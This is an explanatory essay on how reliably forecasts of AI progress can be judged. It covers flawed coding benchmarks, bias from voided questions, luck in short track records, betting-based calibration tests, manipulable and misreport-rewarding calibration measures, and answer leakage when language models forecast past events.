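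OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the flaws could raise or lower scores.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists results but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded its test software in February 2026. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier scores could mistake an effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

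### When the missing answers are mostly "yes"

A deterministic method can treat a voided question as if it had never been asked. Its bounds then hold for the questions that resolve, however people decide which ones to void. They don't apply to the full list of questions, so the forecasts can have a large bias over that list even when the bounds hold.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 60 benchmark records a 25% chance of being broken, and a rival gives each a 50% chance. Developers break 30 of the records. But in 20 of those cases, models do so well that the organisers retire the benchmark before the closing date, and the forecasting site voids the question.

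| | Events observed | Calibration error, 25% forecasts | Average Brier score, 25% forecasts | Calibration error, 50% forecasts | Average Brier score, 50% forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 questions | 30 | 15 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The 40 that resolve | 10 | 0 | 0.19 | 10 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 25% underestimated progress but now appears perfectly calibrated, while the one who correctly said 50% appears too optimistic. If the aggregating algorithm had given them equal starting weights, the 25% forecaster would end with about 148 times the other's weight. With all 60 answers, the 50% forecaster would have ended with about 1,800 times the other's weight.

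To treat the resolved questions as a fair sample, one has to assume that, among questions with the same forecast, those with the answer "yes" are as likely to resolve as those with the answer "no". If they are not, then

$$\text{observed odds of "yes"} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{share of "yes" questions that resolve}}{\text{share of "no" questions that resolve}}.$$

In the example, the true odds of "yes" are 1 to 1, but only a third of the "yes" questions resolve, while all the "no" questions do. The observed odds are therefore 1 to 3, so 25% of the resolved questions are "yes". A forecaster who knew the shares that resolve could correct for them by counting each resolved "yes" three times. In practice she would have to guess the shares, because nobody records the answers to voided questions.

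The assumption is doubtful for AI. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and a benchmark near its ceiling is likely to be retired. Fast progress would then remove the questions on which cautious forecasters did worst. The bias could also go the other way if organisers abandon a benchmark because nobody makes progress on it.

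We can still calculate the best and worst cases without any assumptions. In the example, the missing answers could all be "no" or all be "yes", so the true frequency lies between 17% and 50%. The same calculation applies to the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecasts for the three resolved questions had an average Brier score of 0.26. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, the average over all four questions would have been 0.28 if it had raised the rating and 0.23 if it had left the rating alone. The latter is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

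Some questions are missing from forecasting records because nobody asked them. About half of AI Digest's survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, which have published scores and clear rules. Respondents were much less accurate when forecasting company revenue, so more such questions would probably have made their record worse. Epoch AI also warns that tasks such as those in RE-Bench are tidier than real research, with quick feedback and few things happening at once.

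## What can a short track record prove?

Even if every question resolves, a few dozen outcomes reveal little about the forecaster. A calibration guarantee comes from a proof about a method, so it holds before any question resolves. Superforecasters, AI specialists and language models mostly don't use such methods, so only their results can show whether they are calibrated. How much the results show depends on how many of the questions are independent, who chose them, and whether the forecaster was trying to pass a test.

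### Luck in 38 questions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance on each of 38 questions, the number that have resolved from the 2022 tournament, and 20% is the true chance each time. If the questions are independent, there is a 96% chance that between 3 and 12 of the events happen, a frequency of 8% to 32%. If the true chance were 30%, the frequency would still fall in this range about two times in three, so the record would usually not reveal an error of ten percentage points.

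Now suppose the 38 questions depend on only four independent events, each of which settles nine or ten of them. There is a 41% chance that none of the 38 resolves "yes", and an 18% chance that about half or more do. If all 38 questions were independent, the chance of half or more would be about 1 in 29,000. Even an average correlation of 0.23 between the outcomes makes the observed frequency as uncertain as it would be with four independent questions.

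In short records, luck can also only increase the measured calibration error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose true error is zero. The number of events in each group of forecasts will usually be above or below its expected value, and gaps in different groups don't cancel. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, give an example in which a truthful forecaster's average error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt T$.

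The table shows the average error that a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect from independent questions, divided equally between the groups.

| Questions | Two groups (25% and 75%) | Ten groups (5%, 15%, …, 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With 40 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster typically shows a larger calibration error than someone with unlimited data whose forecasts are all ten points too low. A fairer check is to simulate many sets of outcomes from the forecaster's own probabilities and count how often the simulated error is at least as large as the observed one. This still requires an assumption about how the outcomes are correlated.

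### Betting against a forecaster

People also tend to check a record as the answers come in, which invalidates most standard tests. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters and compared them with a test that should wrongly declare one better 5% of the time. When they applied the test after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions and stopped at the first significant result, the error rate was 12%.

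Waiting until the end to test forecasts can also hide bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year. The two biases may cancel out by December, and a test on the whole year would then miss both.

A test based on betting avoids this choice. A sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the forecaster at the odds her probabilities imply. If she says $p$ and he believes the chance is $q$, he multiplies his capital by

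$$\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

If the forecaster's probability $p$ is right, the bettor's expected multiplier is $p\cdot\frac qp+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1$. His expected capital therefore stays at 1 however he picks his bets, provided he places each one before seeing its outcome. His capital is thus an e-value, the payoff of a bet that would be worth at most 1 on average if the hypothesis were true.

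He may stop whenever he likes, for example as soon as his capital reaches 20. His expected capital is still at most 1, so his chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, and it lets him reject her calibration at the 5% level as soon as he reaches 20, without fixing the number of questions in advance.

Suppose she always says 20% and he bets on the actual frequency. The table shows roughly how long he needs.

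| Actual frequency | Typical growth in capital per question | Questions to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 106 |
| 40% | 11% | 29 |
| 50% | 25% | 13 |
| 60% | 47% | 8 |

Large errors show up sooner than small ones. A bettor who doesn't know the actual frequency can split his capital equally between bets on the four possible frequencies. He then always has at least a quarter of what the best bet alone would have earned. When the frequency is 50%, he needs about 20 questions to detect the error instead of 13.

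Arnold and colleagues extend the test to forecasts that give a probability distribution, for example over benchmark scores. If the distributions are calibrated, results are equally likely to fall at any percentile. A sceptic who suspects that the forecasts are too low could place a bet that multiplies his capital by 1.5 if a score falls in the upper half of the forecaster's distribution and by 0.5 if it falls in the lower half. The 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so this bet would have halved the sceptic's capital.

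Betting can also be used to compare two forecasters. Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every question. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the other was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, consider the hypothesis too strict to be plausible for unrelated forecasters. They instead test which forecaster is better on average, building on Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic approach to probability. This test doesn't assume that conditions stay the same.

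They applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were more accurate on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Two good forecasters are hard to tell apart by any method. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contain substantial noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

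Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that these tests are less likely to detect a real difference than tests with a fixed number of questions. But on rain forecasts for four European airports, both kinds of test led to largely the same conclusions.

### Sixty-five to one

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament seem to favour the domain experts heavily. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. The product of these, called the likelihood ratio, is about 65. On a scale that Henzi and Ziegel quote, an e-value between 31.6 and 100 is "very strong" evidence.

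Even taken at face value, this would count against the superforecasters' probabilities without supporting the experts'. By the same calculation, saying 50% every time beats the experts by 31 to 1. The calculation also doesn't test which group had the better Brier score. The forecaster closer to the true chance has the better expected Brier score, so in Henzi and Ziegel's test for that score, the bet is against the midpoint between the two forecasts. That test gives an e-value of only 4.7 for the four results.

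But neither figure comes from a fair test, because the four results were chosen for being surprisingly good, which favours whichever group expected more progress. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The thresholds also favour the experts. They were taken from the results, so a forecaster always gains by giving more probability to high scores. Suppose the experts' probability of exceeding any score were the square root of the superforecasters', which is roughly how the two compare on MMLU and QuALITY. Even if the superforecasters' distributions were exactly right, the ratio of the experts' probability to theirs would average 2 per question, and the product of these ratios would average 16 over four independent questions. A valid test would compare the probabilities each group gave to the actual score itself.

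Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each forecast could take earlier answers into account. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, before any of the four results. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, but they never stated that figure. If they thought one underlying trend would decide all four questions, they could have put the joint chance as high as 2.3%. The experts could likewise have put it at 8.6%, and using these two figures would reduce the ratio from 65 to 3.7.

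When the dependence between e-values is unknown, one can average them instead of multiplying them. *E-values* (2019) proves that, among methods that treat all the e-values alike, the average is essentially the only useful one. The average of the four ratios is 2.9, which counts as "poor" evidence on the same scale, and averaging still doesn't correct for the selection of questions or the thresholds. For answers that arrive $h$ rounds late, Henzi and Ziegel multiply only the results that are $h$ rounds apart, then average the $h$ products. In their simulations, longer delays made real differences harder to detect.

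### Passing a test without knowing anything

A long record can also mislead if the forecaster knows the test in advance. Foster and Vohra's randomised method passes a calibration test in the long run whatever happens, and it needs no knowledge of AI. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that many other tests have the same problem.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, explain the result with a tester, Alice, and a supposed expert, Bob. Alice sees Bob's forecasts and the outcomes for a fixed number of rounds, then passes or fails him. She wants a test that anyone who states the true chances will pass with probability at least 95%, whatever those chances are. Even if Bob knows nothing about the subject, he can pass any such test with probability arbitrarily close to 95% by drawing his forecasts at random in a suitable way.

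The proof uses the same minimax argument as Hart's proof of calibration. It starts from the fact that Bob could pass the test if he knew the true chances and stated them.

Bob can also pass the betting test if he knows the sceptic's rule and the sceptic's stake changes gradually with the forecast. He can then choose a forecast at which the sceptic gains nothing from either outcome. This method is called defensive forecasting, and Choe and Ramdas used it as one of their baselines for forecasting baseball games. It gave the Washington Nationals a 49% to 52% chance of winning each of the seven games of the 2019 World Series.

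Longer records do not remove the problem, because Eran Shmaya extended the theorem to infinite sequences in 2008. Assuming that the order of the outcomes carries no information does not help either when the data are finite. Sandroni and Shmaya found that a test can defeat every uninformed strategy if Alice can make that assumption and also has an infinite record, but neither condition holds for AI progress.

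*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes what this means for someone hiring an expert. Alice pays Bob a fee for his forecasts and imposes a larger penalty if they fail her test. Suppose the fee is worth 1 to Bob and the penalty costs him 10. An informed expert with a 5% risk of failure expects to gain 0.5, so he accepts. An uninformed expert can have nearly the same risk, so he accepts too. A penalty high enough to deter him would also deter the informed expert.

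The theorem proves that a strategy for passing the test exists, but doesn't show how to compute it. It also concerns forecasters who know the test and try to pass it, and most people who forecast AI progress probably do neither. Still, we can't tell from a pass alone whether a forecaster knows about AI or is just good at passing the test.

Olszewski and Sandroni's test gets around the theorem by requiring Bob's whole theory in advance, including what he would forecast after every possible sequence of outcomes. It accepts the true theory with probability one, and every random method of choosing theories fails on some sequences. But those sequences may be improbable, and for any finite list of ways nature might behave, Bob can still make his chance of failure as small as he likes. An AI forecaster taking the test would also have to state today what she would forecast in 2030 after every possible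 run of benchmark results.

Comparing forecasters by a proper score on the same questions is more practical. An uninformed rival can't get a better expected score than a forecaster who states the true chances, but can nearly match her by copying, so forecasts should stay secret until everyone has submitted. There is also no fixed score that every honest forecaster can reach. On fair coin tosses, even a forecaster who states the true chances scores 0.25. A rule that passes only scores below 0.1 would therefore reject her, and the theorem doesn't apply to the rule only because it can reject such a forecaster.

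Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking: Bots Are Closing the Gap* reports that the top bot and the professional forecasters were both well calibrated. Both would have passed a calibration test, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that did not.

### Measures that reward misreporting

Scoring by calibration error can also give an informed forecaster a reason to lie. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which questions come in groups of three. The first is a coin toss, the second is certain to resolve "no" and the third "yes". A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 groups, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, so her calibration error is about 4.

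A dishonest forecaster also says 50% for the toss. She then says 50% for the event she knows will not happen if the toss lands heads, or for the one she knows will happen if it lands tails. Exactly half of her 50% forecasts come true, so her calibration error is zero. But her total Brier score is 50, twice the truthful forecaster's 25, because in every group she ignores what she knows about the second event.

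Haghtalab and colleagues found similar problems in all the established calibration measures they examined, including smooth calibration error, calibration distance and U-calibration error. Their alternative averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets that each contain about half the questions. A forecaster then gains little by using a later forecast to offset an earlier error, because many subsets contain only one of the two. Under this measure, truthful forecasting always has an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

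Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that when answers arrive one at a time, any measure that reliably separates calibrated from uncalibrated forecasts in the long run leaves some incentive to misreport. Suppose $n$ coin tosses all land tails, and $n$ events that are certain to happen come next. An honest forecaster gave heads a 50% chance on every toss, and heads never came up. If she keeps saying 50% for the certain events, half of the events she gave a 50% chance will have happened, and her record will look perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores the order of the questions must reward this, and a longer argument covers measures that take order into account.

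The probability that $n$ fair coin flips all land tails is only $2^{-n}$, so the incentive to lie can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which lying can reduce the expected error only by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as $T$ grows. To do this, they subtract an allowance for luck from an ordinary calibration measure and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

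The impossibility does not hold if forecasters submit every answer before seeing any outcome, as in a yearly survey about AI. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives simple measures for that case under which honest reporting is always optimal. These measures do not make a short record more informative.

### From next year's benchmarks to 2100

One aim of the 2022 tournament was to use short-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the results give no reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse. The results also do not show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody can test that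 until some of those questions resolve.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but some may still provide little evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he does not.

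*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the arrival of AGI is a single event, so no record of forecasting it can exist beforehand. Good calibration on precise questions about next year's benchmarks may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future. The review also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. It cites an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from failed past predictions.

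Simulated worlds can be used to test long-range forecasts without a long wait for the outcomes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models reports on games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, and asked what would happen later. The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead. The latter is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Calibration also deteriorated. In a companion analysis of treasury forecasts, about half the results at the longest horizons fell below a model's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

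One could also run the same Freeciv game many times from the same starting point and compare a forecast with how often the event happens, which would remove most of the luck. But skill at Freeciv is an uncertain guide to skill elsewhere. Across 30 models, the correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions was 0.43. Lee and colleagues warn that the game's computer opponents follow fixed rules, whereas people adapt.

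### Remembered answers and replaced models

An AI system can produce a long record in a day by answering questions about the past, but its training data may include the answers. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes one set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. When the paper was written, the newest models had training data from after that period. The paper's benchmark, ForecastBench, therefore uses only questions about events that have not yet happened.

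On a test with past questions, a model can improve its score a lot by remembering a few answers. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. A model that would otherwise score 0.101 could match the superforecasters by remembering one answer in five.

Answers can also leak through news searches, for instance if someone updates an article after the event. Lu tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, using news gathered later but filtered by publication date. For another 130 questions, she collected the news on the day each question opened. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly, which suggests that her filter let little leaked information through. The gap between training data and questions was narrow for two DeepSeek models, whose knowledge cutoff of 1 July 2024 was three days before her first questions.

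Even a clean record applies only to the version of the model that made the forecasts. Bastani and colleagues estimate that language models' Brier scores improve by about 0.016 a year, so an old record probably understates how well current models forecast. But that improvement is an average across models, and a new version may be overconfident on questions where the old one was cautious. In Lu's main set, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 with a standard error of 0.010, which is more than half the average yearly improvement. Several hundred questions were therefore too few to measure one version's accuracy to within a year's improvement.

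The human forecasts used for comparison also go out of date, which is part of Good Judgment's objection to ForecastBench. Long-term questions make the problem worse, because a model asked today about AI progress in 2030 will probably be obsolete before anyone can score its forecast.
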